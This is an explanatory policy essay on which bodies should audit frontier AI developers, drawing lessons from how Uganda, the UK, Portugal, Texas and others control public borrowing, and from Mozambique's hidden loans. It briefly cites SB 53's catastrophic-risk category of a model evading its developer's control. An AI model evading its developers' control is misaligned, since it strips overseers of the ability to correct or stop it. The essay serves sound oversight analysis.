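# Which bodies should hold mandatory audit authority over frontier AI developers

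## What audit authority is and what it would cover at an AI developer

Audit authority is a legal power to examine an organisation's records, systems and staff against a stated standard and to report the result. Public auditors hold it over ministries and public funds. Lawmakers in the United States are debating whether anyone should hold it over frontier AI developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models. The candidates are private audit firms, government inspectorates, legislatures with their audit offices, and attorneys general. The disagreement is partly about power and trust and partly due to confusion over the word "audit", which people use for anything from testing a model to deciding whether its developer may release it.

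### The three parties to an audit

Most countries have a supreme audit institution, their highest public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office or the UK National Audit Office. These bodies set common standards through INTOSAI, their international association. Under INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), an audit involves at least three separate parties. The responsible party runs the activity being audited or answers for it. The auditor examines the activity and reports to the intended users, who may be a legislature, an oversight body, a board or the general public. The auditor must measure the activity against criteria that the intended users can see.

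At an AI developer, the company is the responsible party. The audit's users are a more scattered group than a parliament: regulators, business customers, insurers, investors, and people who have never used the product but could be harmed by a serious accident. Most of them could not check the company themselves even if it gave them access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private-sector audits of these companies, that publication alone cannot solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret.

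An auditor can work in two ways. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures itself against the criteria and the auditor gathers evidence on whether its account is accurate. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses the subject and does the measuring. At an AI developer, an auditor doing attestation might check the company's statement that it followed its testing procedure for a new model. In direct reporting, the auditor might decide to find out how many employees can copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), even if the company has never made a claim about it.

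An auditor's conclusions also vary in strength. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states positively that the organisation does or does not meet the criteria. With limited assurance, the auditor does fewer checks and states only that they found nothing to suggest the organisation fails the criteria. A hurried reader can easily mistake this for the stronger conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI and place the best current practice at the lowest level. Only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

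An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may also disclaim, meaning decline to give an opinion. Legal authority can help an auditor get that evidence. Anyone can audit a willing company by agreement, and nearly all the deeper outside scrutiny of AI developers has so far worked that way. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A legal mandate would take at least some of those choices away from developers.

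### Financial, compliance and performance audits

Public auditors divide their work into three kinds. In a financial audit, the auditor forms an opinion on whether an organisation's financial information is free from material misstatement due to fraud or error. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether activities, transactions and information conform to the "authorities" that govern the organisation. INTOSAI defines these to include laws, regulations, policies, established codes and agreed terms. In a performance audit, the auditor examines whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, and what causes any shortfall.

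A financial audit would be the least useful kind for someone worried about AI risk. It could confirm that a developer spent what it reported on research, but not how much of that was safety-relevant spending, meaning money, compute and staff time devoted to preventing harm from the developer's models, because no agreed accounting definition of such spending exists. A compliance audit looks more promising because the rules it checks against can include an organisation's own policies, so an auditor could compare a developer's conduct with its published promises.

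Those promises come in two forms, which the law treats differently. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires the larger developers to write, publish and comply with one. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

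A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to do, fund or refrain from something for safety, whether or not the law enforces it. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators at his company would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty. A developer that breaks a promise made elsewhere is liable under the statute only if the breach also involves conduct the statute covers, such as making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

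The usual definition of a frontier developer comes from the same statute. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports a handful of models above it in 2026, with about 30 projected by 2027.

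Compute is a crude proxy for danger. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. But before training starts, a company can estimate how much compute it will use, while it cannot know how capable the result will be. That seems a decent reason to use compute in a statute that imposes penalties.

### Compliance is not adequacy

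Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model before release for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A compliance auditor collects the release dates, test logs and sign-offs, and finds that the company kept its promise because it tested each of the year's four new models before release.

An adequacy assessor examines the same test and asks whether it would have caught a dangerous model. It might not have if the questions covered only textbook material, the company set the alarm threshold too high for any model to trip, or the testers gave up as soon as the model refused to answer. A developer can therefore pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment on the same files. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, separates the two. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a yearly compliance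 audit and, for the very largest developers only, a continuing assessment of whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Compliance audits are the easier of the two to mandate because the criteria are already written, but the developer wrote them. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. It lists the topics a framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the company. Adding a compliance audit to that penalty would give a cautious company lawyer good reason to promise less and in vaguer terms. INTOSAI's standard offers some protection, because auditors must consider whether their criteria are relevant, complete and understandable before using them. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" ought to fail that check.

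Adequacy assessment avoids this problem but has another, which is that nobody has settled how much protection against an AI catastrophe is enough. The most similar public audit is the performance audit, but a performance auditor can usually start from a programme's stated aims. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI developer. An adequacy finding therefore rests heavily on the assessor's own judgement, so the choice of body matters more for adequacy than for compliance, where two competent auditors with the same files should reach roughly the same conclusion.

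### What an audit leaves to others

Policy proposals tend to combine audits with other measures. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for new legislation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state-set baseline standards, independent testing and verification throughout a model's life, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license the auditors. Only the independent verification is an audit in the ordinary sense, and one could support it while opposing the rest.

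Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measurements such as running a model on tasks and recording what it does. They distinguish it from verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Auditors do both, and they examine the whole organisation as well as the model. A company whose model tests well may still have managers who ignore bad results or a network that thieves can break into, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

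Inspection, in the sense of going to a site and looking, is one way of gathering evidence. INTOSAI lists it alongside interviews, recalculation and repeating a procedure. Auditors can do much of their work without a site visit, and an official who inspects a data centre is not necessarily conducting an audit.

A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts. It belongs to a wider family called prior review: checks that somebody must pass before an act, such as a loan, takes legal effect. Auditors mostly examine what has already happened, and a bad report does not by itself stop the company from carrying on. (Licensing the auditors, as the California recommendations envisage, is a separate matter from licensing developers, though the same word serves for both.)

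Enforcement means orders and penalties. Under SB 53, only the attorney general may sue for the civil penalty, so an auditor who found a clear breach could only report it. In some countries, the supreme audit institution is a court with authority over the officials who handle public money, and it can issue binding decisions. Whether to separate auditing from punishment is therefore a choice, and both options have drawbacks. Staff may talk less freely to an auditor who can fine their employer, but managers may ignore an auditor without that power.

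### What an auditor could examine

The possible subjects go well beyond the models. The questions below are examples of what an auditor with enough access could try to answer.

| Subject | Evidence | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Safety framework and its earlier versions, public pledges, board minutes | Did the company do what it published, and did it explain its changes to the text? |
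| Spending | Ledgers, staffing lists, records of compute allocation | Did the safety teams receive the computing time that the company promised them? |
| Internal controls | Release approvals, reporting lines, written objections | Who had the power to stop a release, and did anyone try? |
| Security | Access logs, protections around model weights | How many people could copy the weights without anyone noticing? |
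| Model tests | Test designs, raw results, transcripts of attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Do the raw results support the published summary? |
| Incident records | Internal incident logs, reports to authorities | Did the company report every incident it had to report, and on time? |

Auditors will need more than documents for most of these. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor overwhelmed with a million documents makes no more progress than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Audit findings also go out of date faster than annual accounts. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change their systems so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it stops being valid.

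In late 2026, American law covers most of this list by requiring disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. California's new audit laws regulate who may act as an auditor but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September mentions internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes.

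### Why compare this with public borrowing?

Governments face an older version of the same problem when they borrow. A finance minister signs a loan and leaves office, and taxpayers repay it for decades. With a guarantee, the state promises to repay another body's loan if that body cannot. This is worse because the state spends nothing when it signs, and the promise may not appear in the budget. Accountants call it a contingent liability, an obligation that falls due only if a specified event happens. In both cases, an executive commits other people to future costs they cannot see, so someone independent has to examine those commitments on their behalf.

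A developer's decision to train a powerful model resembles a decision to issue a guarantee. The company makes the decision and receives most of the early gains, while much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on outsiders who, as Brundage and colleagues put it, have little ability to scrutinise or contest what happens. The decision exposes them to that risk immediately, although the harm would come later and may never come. Legislatures' long experience with such decisions is useful here, and they have generally split the job of checking them among several bodies.

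The comparison with public auditing fails on funding, because a developer is a private company that spends its own and its investors' money and owes parliament no budget. INTOSAI grounds public auditing in the use of resources "derived from taxation and other sources" to serve citizens, and describes the management of public resources as a matter of trust. A ministry's auditor can compare spending with the amount and purpose that parliament approved. A developer's auditor has no equivalent benchmark unless a statute sets one or the company has promised one.

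The debts don't match very well either. A loan has an amount, an interest rate and a repayment date, and even a guarantee has a face value that an auditor can add to a total, but nobody can put a face value on the chance that a model helps someone carry out an attack. Taxpayers are also legally bound to service the state's debt, whereas the victims of an AI accident would owe nothing and might sue for the harm done to them.

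Public-sector auditing offers a reason for an outside check on AI developers and some tested ways to divide the work, but it doesn't provide a legal basis. The usual justification for a public audit is that the money belongs to the public. That justification is missing for an AI company, so a legislature that wanted its audit office to audit one would have to justify this by the danger to the public and write a mandate to match.

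## How the law divides control of public borrowing

Controlling a public loan involves five jobs: authorising the debt, certifying that it is lawful, recording it, auditing the record, and making sure that someone acts on any problems the auditor finds. Governments usually divide these jobs among several bodies, but they differ on the order of the jobs and on which body can stop a loan.

### One loan in Uganda

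The African Development Fund, which lends to poorer African countries on easy terms, proposed to lend Uganda about $122 million for a power line to South Sudan. According to allAfrica's *Parliament Scrutinises New Loan Requests for Infrastructure Development*, the request went to parliament's Committee on National Economy when the public debt had reached 116.2 trillion Ugandan shillings. Ugandan law sets out most of the steps that such a loan must go through.

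Under the Parliament of Uganda's *Public Finance Management Act, 2015*, only the finance minister may borrow or issue guarantees for the government. Public corporations, state enterprises and local councils need the minister's agreement before doing anything that could leave the state with a debt. Parliament has since amended the Act, so some details may have changed. The Ministry of Finance's *Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for the Approval, Acquisition, Implementation and Performance* (2025), which cover projects that rely on foreign loans, also provide for internal stages within the executive, with a Cabinet sub-committee and working groups.

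Under the simplified text of Uganda's constitution on ICT Policy Africa, the government must have the attorney general's legal advice when it concludes an agreement, unless parliament provides otherwise by law. This advisory role falls well short of a veto, and the attorney general also sits in the cabinet that wants the loan. Lenders provide some of the missing rigour, because international development banks commonly refuse to release money until a government lawyer has confirmed in writing that the agreement binds the country.

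Parliament has the real power to refuse a loan. Under article 159 of Uganda's constitution (Constitute Project, *Uganda 1995 (rev. 2017)*, 2017), the terms of a loan must go before parliament and have no effect until members approve them by resolution, which is a single vote of the house. Under the 2015 Act, nobody can enforce a loan that lacks this approval. The lender could therefore lose its money if the government skips the vote, so its lawyers have a strong reason to check that the vote took place.

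The Act's wording leaves some room for argument about when Parliament must approve a loan. ENSafrica's *Contracting with government*, a law firm's commentary, rejects the idea that approval could wait until a lender tries to enforce the loan, since Parliament might then turn down a debt after the government had already taken the money. The firm reads the Act as requiring approval when the government takes the loan, which seems the only reading a sensible lender could accept.

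The Act's sections on borrowing set no minimum period for members to examine a loan's terms. On 16 December 2025, the Speaker announced a change to that day's agenda so that the finance minister could present a loan request, according to the official record of the Parliament of Uganda (2025). The sections also exempt from the vote loans for managing monetary policy and money that the government raises by selling securities, which are tradable debts such as bonds. A separate clause limits the year's bills and bonds to the value in the annual budget but exempts "a loan raised through the issuance of securities", which on its face removes most of the limit.

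After approving a loan, Uganda's parliament must separately approve each year's spending on the project. The borrowed money normally goes into the Consolidated Fund, the state's main account. Before any of it is withdrawn, the Auditor-General, the country's highest auditor, must issue a "grant of credit" confirming that the withdrawal has legal authority. The minister may sign the warrant that releases the funds only after this confirmation. The Auditor-General therefore controls withdrawals as well as auditing the spending afterwards.

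The Accountant-General compiles the government's accounts. In each ministry or agency, an accounting officer answers personally to parliament for its money and must send its accounts to the Auditor-General within two months of the end of the financial year. The minister must give parliament a detailed report on the public debt by 1 April, nine months after the financial year ends. Each ministry has internal auditors, but their chief, the Internal Auditor General, answers to the Secretary to the Treasury, a senior official of the department that does the borrowing.

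Under article 163 of the constitution, the Auditor-General reports on the accounts every year, and parliament has six months to debate the report and act on it. The Public Accounts Committee leads this work. A different committee examined the loan at the start, so the members who recommended the power line may never hear from the auditor whether it was built. They have another way to ask, because the president must tell parliament, whenever parliament chooses, how the government used each loan and how the loan performed.

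Repayment needs no further vote. Each year, the government of the day pays the principal and interest directly from the Consolidated Fund, even if it had no part in the original decision. Lenders insist on this certainty, but it means parliament has no real chance to refuse the debt after the first vote.

### Loan by loan, or under a general power

Ghana has the same basic rule. In Constitute Project's *Ghana 1992 (rev. 1996)* (1996), the government may borrow only under an act of parliament, and the terms of each loan take effect only after a resolution. Ghana's drafters also extended the rule, "with the necessary modifications by Parliament", to any international business or economic transaction to which the government is a party. They saw that a government can commit future taxpayers through a contract as easily as through a loan.

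That extension has been hard to put into practice. A paper from CDD-Ghana, a Ghanaian think tank, criticises the Supreme Court's reasoning in one case and urges parliament to pass the law that would regulate how it scrutinises such deals. Uganda has had similar trouble with a rule requiring parliament's consent for contracts that commit money over several years. ENSafrica describes a dispute over a specialised hospital at Lubowa. The government first agreed to pay the developer, Finasi, as it completed each stage, then changed the payment terms in December 2018 through a new agreement that included Finasi's financiers. The courts have considered the rule twice, with mixed results.

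Approving each loan separately suits a country that takes out large loans occasionally, but not one that sells bonds every week, which seems to be why Uganda exempts securities. The United Kingdom dropped loan-by-loan approval for nearly all of its borrowing. Section 12 of the National Loans Act 1968 lets the Treasury raise the money it needs on whatever terms it thinks fit. Members of parliament don't vote on particular bonds, and the Act sets no overall ceiling on borrowing.

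British law focuses instead on money leaving the government's accounts. The Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866 combined two older jobs in one officer, the Comptroller and Auditor General. As comptroller, the officer must authorise withdrawals from the Consolidated Fund and the National Loans Fund, the account through which the government borrows, and does so only if parliament has provided the authority. As auditor, the officer heads the National Audit Office and examines the accounts after the year ends. Uganda's grant of credit follows the British pattern.

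The British auditor also looks at how well the government manages its debt. INTOSAI's *Guidelines and other Documents*, a collection from the association's working group on public debt, includes a 2007 National Audit Office review of the Debt Management Office, the agency that has sold government bonds and bills since 1998. Reports like this go to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions senior officials in public and publishes recommendations, and the government replies to each recommendation in writing. Neither the auditor nor the committee can order a change. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the auditor question how well officials have carried out a policy, but not the merits of the policy itself.

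In the United States, Congress sets a dollar limit on most federal debt, and the Treasury decides which securities to sell and when. The limit is a dangerous check to use because Congress votes on raising it after settling taxes and spending. Refusing to raise it at that point threatens default on existing obligations more than it restrains new ones.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal debt but has no say in whether the Treasury may issue more. It mainly audits the Schedules of Federal Debt, in which the Treasury's Fiscal Service reports the government's outstanding securities. INTOSAI's *Guidance on the Audit of Public Debt* (2020) uses this audit as a model of a well-defined scope. The GAO gives an opinion on whether the schedules are fair in all material respects and whether managers kept effective control over the related financial reporting. It also tests whether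 the bureau complied with selected laws, regulations and contracts. The GAO occasionally does broader work. In 2006, it studied how the Treasury could raise cash if a disaster shut the financial markets, starting from what officials had done after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Anyone designing a check on AI developers would face the same choice between reviewing decisions individually and setting general limits. A public body could review a few very large training runs one at a time, but it could hardly review every small change that companies make daily to their deployed models.

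### Prior review in Portugal and Texas

Portugal's state auditor, the Court of Auditors, is made up of judges and reviews public debt in advance. Parliament first authorises the government to borrow and sets the general conditions. Under Law 98/97, which governs the court, acts that increase the long-term debt of the bodies it covers must then go to the judges for a visa, or formal approval.

The judges check that the loan is lawful and, for debt in particular, that it stays within the limits and serves the purposes that parliament has set, but they do not judge whether it is a good idea. They must refuse the visa if the act is void or directly breaks a financial rule. If a lesser illegality could change the financial result, they may grant the visa with a recommendation to avoid it in future. The government cannot make payments under the contract without a visa, and the contract has no further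 effect after a refusal.

The court also has a deadline for refusing a visa. If it has not refused within 30 days, the law treats the act as approved, although the count pauses while the court waits for more information. A deadline like this protects the government from an auditor who delays a decision, but it also rewards anyone who can submit more paperwork than the court's staff can read in a month.

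A problem with prior review is that if an auditor clears a loan and the loan turns out badly, the auditor must then examine a decision in which it took part. Portugal deals with this by dividing its audit court into three chambers, one for prior review, one for later audits and one that tries officials for misusing public money. This helps, although all three still belong to the same court.

In Texas, the attorney general reviews public bonds. Cities, school districts and state agencies there issue bonds to raise money, and chapter 1202 of the Texas Government Code sets the procedure. The issuer's governing body authorises the bond, often after local voters have agreed to it. The issuer then sends the attorney general the bond and the record of proceedings, a full file of the votes, notices and contracts behind it. Lawyers on the attorney general's staff check whether the issuer followed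 the law at every step. If it did, the attorney general must approve the bond and send a legal opinion to the state comptroller, who registers the bond. The issuer can deliver the bond to its buyers only after it is registered. The issuer pays a review fee of 0.1 per cent of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $750 and a maximum of $9,500.

Once the attorney general has approved a bond, the comptroller has registered it and the issuer has issued it, section 1202.006 makes it "valid and incontestable" in any court. A taxpayer who discovers a year later that the council failed to give proper notice of a meeting is too late to challenge the bond on that ground. A constitutional objection may survive, because a statute cannot override the state constitution. Opponents therefore have a reason to sue early, and investors accept lower interest because they need not fear that a judge will cancel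 their bond.

Borrowing in Ghana lacks that protection. In *Centre for Public Interest Law v Attorney General* (2012), campaigners challenged a large loan facility in the Supreme Court of Ghana although parliament had already approved the master agreement. A judgment in the case held that the court could hear the complaint, even about connected agreements that the government had not yet completed. Lenders to Ghana therefore face a risk of court challenges that buyers of Texas bonds mostly avoid.

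The Texas attorney general checks only whether a bond is legal. Approval does not guarantee that the borrower can repay or that the project is needed, and the prospectuses for Texas bonds usually say so. Such a final decision is probably acceptable because the question is narrow. Lawyers can establish from a file whether a council held a valid vote, but not whether an AI model is safe. A certificate that shielded a developer from later lawsuits would leave the people the model harmed to bear the losses from any mistake.

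### Guarantees and other conditional promises

Of the commitments made in public finance, guarantees are the most like a developer's promise about what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, because both are easy to make and then forget.

Under Uganda's Act, the minister may guarantee a loan to a state enterprise, a local council, another body that the Auditor-General audits or a private company, but only with parliament's approval. Before giving a guarantee, the minister must decide that the loan serves the public interest and that the borrower can repay it. Guarantees may not exceed the amount that parliament approved in that year's budget law. With each annual budget, the minister must also give parliament a list of existing guarantees and an analysis of their risks. If the borrower defaults, the state pays out of the Consolidated Fund without a further vote and may claim the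 money and its expenses from the borrower.

The last point is a weakness, because a body that cannot repay its bank is unlikely to repay the government. Most of the protection therefore has to come from judging the borrower before the guarantee is issued, and the Act leaves that judgement to the minister who wants to issue it.

Governments can disclose more than their formal guarantees. The Ministry of Finance's *Annual Report on the Government of Uganda's Contingent Liabilities for FY 2023/24* sets out when guaranteed loans fall due. It also reports how many state-owned enterprises lose money and how many have more short-term debts than short-term assets. People expect the government to rescue a failing state company even if it has never promised to in writing, and the ministry's head warns in the foreword that such liabilities can "materialise unexpectedly".

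Other countries limit the total that the government may commit, or require a step before it commits. Portugal's constitution has parliament limit the total guarantees the government may give each year. In the United Kingdom, under Treasury guidance, departments should notify parliament before they take on a large and unusual liability. They should normally then wait 14 sitting days so that members can object, though the government can still go ahead.

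The United States has the most demanding method. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, a federal agency that wants to guarantee loans must estimate the lifetime cost of the guarantees in today's money, and it generally needs funds from Congress to cover that estimate before it commits. Suppose an agency guarantees a loan of $100 million, expects a one in ten chance of default, and thinks it would recover half of the money. The expected loss is $5 million, before any fees that the borrower pays. The agency must find that $5 million in this year's budget, even if nothing goes wrong for ten years. The method's weak point is the estimated chance of default. An agency can base that estimate on thousands of past loans to students or farmers, but no comparable record exists for catastrophic accidents with AI.

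Auditors can also miss a guarantee because of how public debt is defined. INTOSAI's guidance lists guarantees among the commitments that public debt may include. *Audit of Public Debt Management*, a handbook from IDI, the body that trains public auditors, notes that debt managers commonly use a narrower definition, which counts a guarantee only once the borrower has defaulted and the government has taken over the loan. An auditor using that definition would examine the guarantee only after the government had taken on the debt. In 2024, INTOSAI's governing board approved a separate reference on "fiscal exposures" for auditors who have to examine commitments outside the usual scope of public debt.

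### How auditors examine the debt

INTOSAI's main guidance on auditing public debt is GUID 5250, which replaced seven older documents and is not binding. It applies the three kinds of public audit to debt and gives a real example of each.

The GAO's work on the federal schedules is an example of a financial audit. Chile's auditors conducted a compliance audit of the debt that the central government incurred in 2017, checking whether the finance ministry's transactions followed the rules. India's auditors conducted a performance audit of five years of debt, asking whether the government had a clear legal framework for managing it and a strategy for keeping its risk and cost down.

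Before choosing what to test, the auditor learns how the debt office works and where it might go wrong. The guidance particularly stresses the separation of duties, meaning that the official who authorises a transaction should not also hold the money or keep the accounts. Senior managers need watching too, because they can override the controls that apply to other staff. The auditor also looks for unusual pressures that might push staff to exceed their borrowing limits.

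Auditors interview staff and compare what they say with the written procedures. They recalculate interest, count the loan documents and follow a transaction from planning to final accounting. It also helps to compare the debt figures that a government gives to different readers, such as its lenders, its accountants and its parliament, because a hidden loan may appear in one set but not another. The auditor may treat a refusal to supply information as a serious finding in itself, a rule that would also be useful for AI companies.

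Performance auditors of debt can at least start from arithmetic. INTOSAI gives the basic relation as

D(t+1) = D(t) × (1 + r) + B

where D is the debt, r the interest rate and B the gap between spending, leaving out interest, and revenue. A government that owes 100, pays 5 per cent interest and runs a gap of 2 will owe 107 a year later. Auditors can project this forward and see whether the debt grows faster than the economy.

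Auditors cannot use the equation to determine how much debt is too much. INTOSAI acknowledges that international organisations have not agreed on acceptable levels, and gives two sets of suggested limits for emerging economies. One, from the International Monetary Fund, limits annual debt payments to between 25 and 35 per cent of the government's domestic revenue. The other sets the limit at between 28 and 63 per cent. A government that spends half its domestic revenue on debt payments would exceed the first limit but might meet the second. People have measured public debt for centuries and auditors still have no agreed limit for it, so they are unlikely to have one for AI risk soon.

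Some auditors lack the legal power to apply the guidance in full. INTOSAI warns that the law may not allow an audit institution to examine all public debt, or the debts of large state-controlled companies whose loans the government has guaranteed. The second limit matters because Mozambique's undisclosed loans went to companies of this kind.

### What makes an auditor independent

A power to examine the books has little effect if the government can dismiss the auditor or underfund the office. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which its members first endorsed in 2007, contains eight principles meant to prevent this. Under two of them, a law should spell out the auditor's independence in detail, and the mandate should be broad enough to cover any recipient's use of public money. The declaration leaves the merits of policy to elected politicians unless the legislature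 has specifically asked the auditor to examine them, much as British law does.

The heads of audit institutions should have fixed terms long enough that they need not fear retaliation, and the executive should not control their appointment or removal. In the United States, for example, the head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, and the British Comptroller and Auditor General serves a single ten-year term. Heads of audit institutions should also have legal immunity for their normal work.

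Access should be timely, direct and free. Uganda's Act, for example, requires a bank that holds a government account to hand over financial information about it within 14 days if the Auditor-General asks. A fixed deadline matters because an organisation that does not want to refuse a request outright can delay its answer instead.

The auditor must be free to decide what goes into a report and, unless the law sets a date, when to issue it. The report is usually published after the auditor has delivered it to parliament. The auditor may take the audited body's views into account but does not need its permission.

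Under the principle on follow-up, the auditor should track whether the audited body has dealt with past findings and report on this to the legislature. INTOSAI's debt guidance repeats the advice. Follow-up matters because most audit offices can only recommend, so their influence depends on someone raising the same questions again the next year.

The executive should not control the auditor's access to money and staff, and an auditor who is short of either should be able to appeal directly to the legislature. Debt auditors need specialists in derivatives and computer systems, and INTOSAI expects them to hire from outside when they have none. An office that audited AI developers would have to compete for staff with those same companies, which pay far more.

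Much of this is aspirational. According to the preamble, no audit institution met all of the declaration's detailed provisions. The declaration also covers only the auditor. Uganda's attorney general, who belongs to the cabinet, and the Texas attorney general, who is elected, would both fail several of its tests, yet lenders rely on certifications from both.

| Body | Power | When it acts | Main limit |
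|---|---|---|---|
| Parliaments of Uganda and Ghana | Approve or reject the terms of each loan | Before the loan takes effect | Uganda exempts securities, and members may have little time |
| Uganda's attorney general | Advises on the agreement | Before the government concludes it | Cannot veto it and sits in the cabinet |
| Uganda's Auditor-General | Approves withdrawals, then audits the accounts | Before money leaves the fund and after the year ends | Depends on parliament to act on findings |
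| UK Comptroller and Auditor General | Authorises withdrawals, then audits the accounts | Before money leaves the funds and after the year ends | Cannot question the merits of policy |
| UK Public Accounts Committee | Questions officials and makes recommendations | After the auditor reports | Cannot order a change |
| US Congress | Sets a ceiling on most federal debt | After it has settled taxes and spending | Refusal threatens default |
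| US Government Accountability Office | Audits the debt schedules and the controls behind them | Every year, after the borrowing | Cannot stop a bond sale |
| Portugal's Court of Auditors | Grants or refuses a visa | Before payments begin | Checks legality only, and 30 days of silence counts as approval |
| Texas attorney general | Approves public securities | Before the issuer delivers them | Checks legality only, and later challenges mostly fail even if the review missed something |

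## What borrowing oversight has caught and missed

Oversight of public borrowing can fail in four ways. The responsible body may lack the legal power to examine or stop a debt, access to the records, or enough skilled staff to make sense of them. It may also report a problem that nobody fixes. Mozambique's undisclosed loans involved several of these failures, but mostly a lack of access to records.

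### Five guarantees in Mozambique

In 2013 and 2014, Mozambique's government backed loans to three new companies. ProIndicus was supposed to patrol the sea, EMATUM to fish for tuna, and Mozambique Asset Management (MAM) to repair ships. The state owned all three, directly or indirectly, but they were legally private companies. A senior official of SISE, the state intelligence service, chaired all three boards. Most of what the public knows about the loans comes from *Independent audit related to loans contracted by ProIndicus S.A., EMATUM S.A* (2017), a summary of an inquiry by Kroll, a corporate investigations firm.

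ProIndicus agreed to borrow $372 million from the bank Credit Suisse on 28 February 2013, and the finance ministry guaranteed the loan the same day. In June the ministry guaranteed another $250 million for the company. It guaranteed $850 million for EMATUM on 30 August and, on 20 May 2014, a $535 million loan to MAM from the Russian-owned bank VTB Capital. By November 2014, ProIndicus had borrowed $622 million and earned nothing. SISE then asked for a fifth guarantee, of $278 million, arguing that new money would avoid triggering the earlier ones. The ministry agreed in December, but ProIndicus never drew the money.

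The three loans totaled just over $2 billion. The banks deducted $199.7 million in fees and sent the other $1.8 billion directly to the contractor, the Privinvest group, in the United Arab Emirates.

Mozambique's constitution allowed only parliament to authorise such debt, and the budget law capped the guarantees the government could give. The guarantees broke both rules, according to Club of Mozambique, a news site. Kroll found that neither parliament nor the Administrative Court, the country's highest public auditor, helped assess or approve them. After the first guarantee, only two officials reviewed the requests, and the people making them warned the officials not to involve anyone else.

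The official who signed for the ministry admitted to Kroll that they had knowingly broken the budget laws, and said SISE had argued for it on national security grounds. The other official, who had signed the opinions supporting the guarantees for ProIndicus and MAM, joined EMATUM's board four weeks before the ministry guaranteed EMATUM's loan. EMATUM paid that official $95,000 over the following year.

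Investors knew about EMATUM's debt because it took the form of bonds, but they did not know about the other two loans, worth about $1.2 billion. *Hidden Debt Revelations* (Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues, 2024) describes how those loans came to light. EMATUM's boats caught less than 5 per cent of the tuna the company had expected, and in early 2016 most of its bondholders agreed to new repayment terms without knowing what else the state owed. That April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the other loans, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) confirmed them. Mozambique defaulted in January 2017.

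### An audit without powers

Mozambique's attorney general's office, which also runs public prosecutions, requested an international audit as part of a criminal investigation, according to its press release on Club of Mozambique (2017). Zitamar's newsletter *Let the investigation begin* reported the choice of Kroll in early November 2016. Sweden's embassy hired the firm and paid for the audit. Kroll initially had 90 days but, Club of Mozambique reported, needed three extensions and delivered its report in May 2017.

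Kroll cautioned that its work, which people called an audit, was not a statutory audit and did not follow international auditing standards. Kroll also had no audit authority of its own and relied on the companies, officials, banks and contractor to hand over documents voluntarily. It could not promise them confidentiality.

The companies' chairman repeatedly refused to explain how they had spent the money, saying the information was "classified". SISE also refused Kroll's requests. Club of Mozambique reported that, after the summary came out, António Carlos do Rosário confirmed in a letter that he was the unnamed chairman and boasted of throwing two of the investigators out of his office.

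Kroll got around some of these refusals by asking other institutions for the same records. The banks supplied loan agreements, Privinvest supplied contracts, and the central bank helped to obtain account statements from local banks. A loan is easier to trace than most promises because the lender also has a copy of the agreement. If an AI developer quietly cut the computing time it had promised to its safety team, there might be no record of the cut outside the company, except perhaps at a cloud provider.

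Even so, Kroll could not explain at least $500 million of the spending. The finance ministry told Kroll that this part of EMATUM's loan had gone into the 2014 national budget, for maritime security equipment. The chairman said the money had bought military equipment, and produced a supporting letter that the official concerned refused to sign. The contractor denied supplying any weapons.

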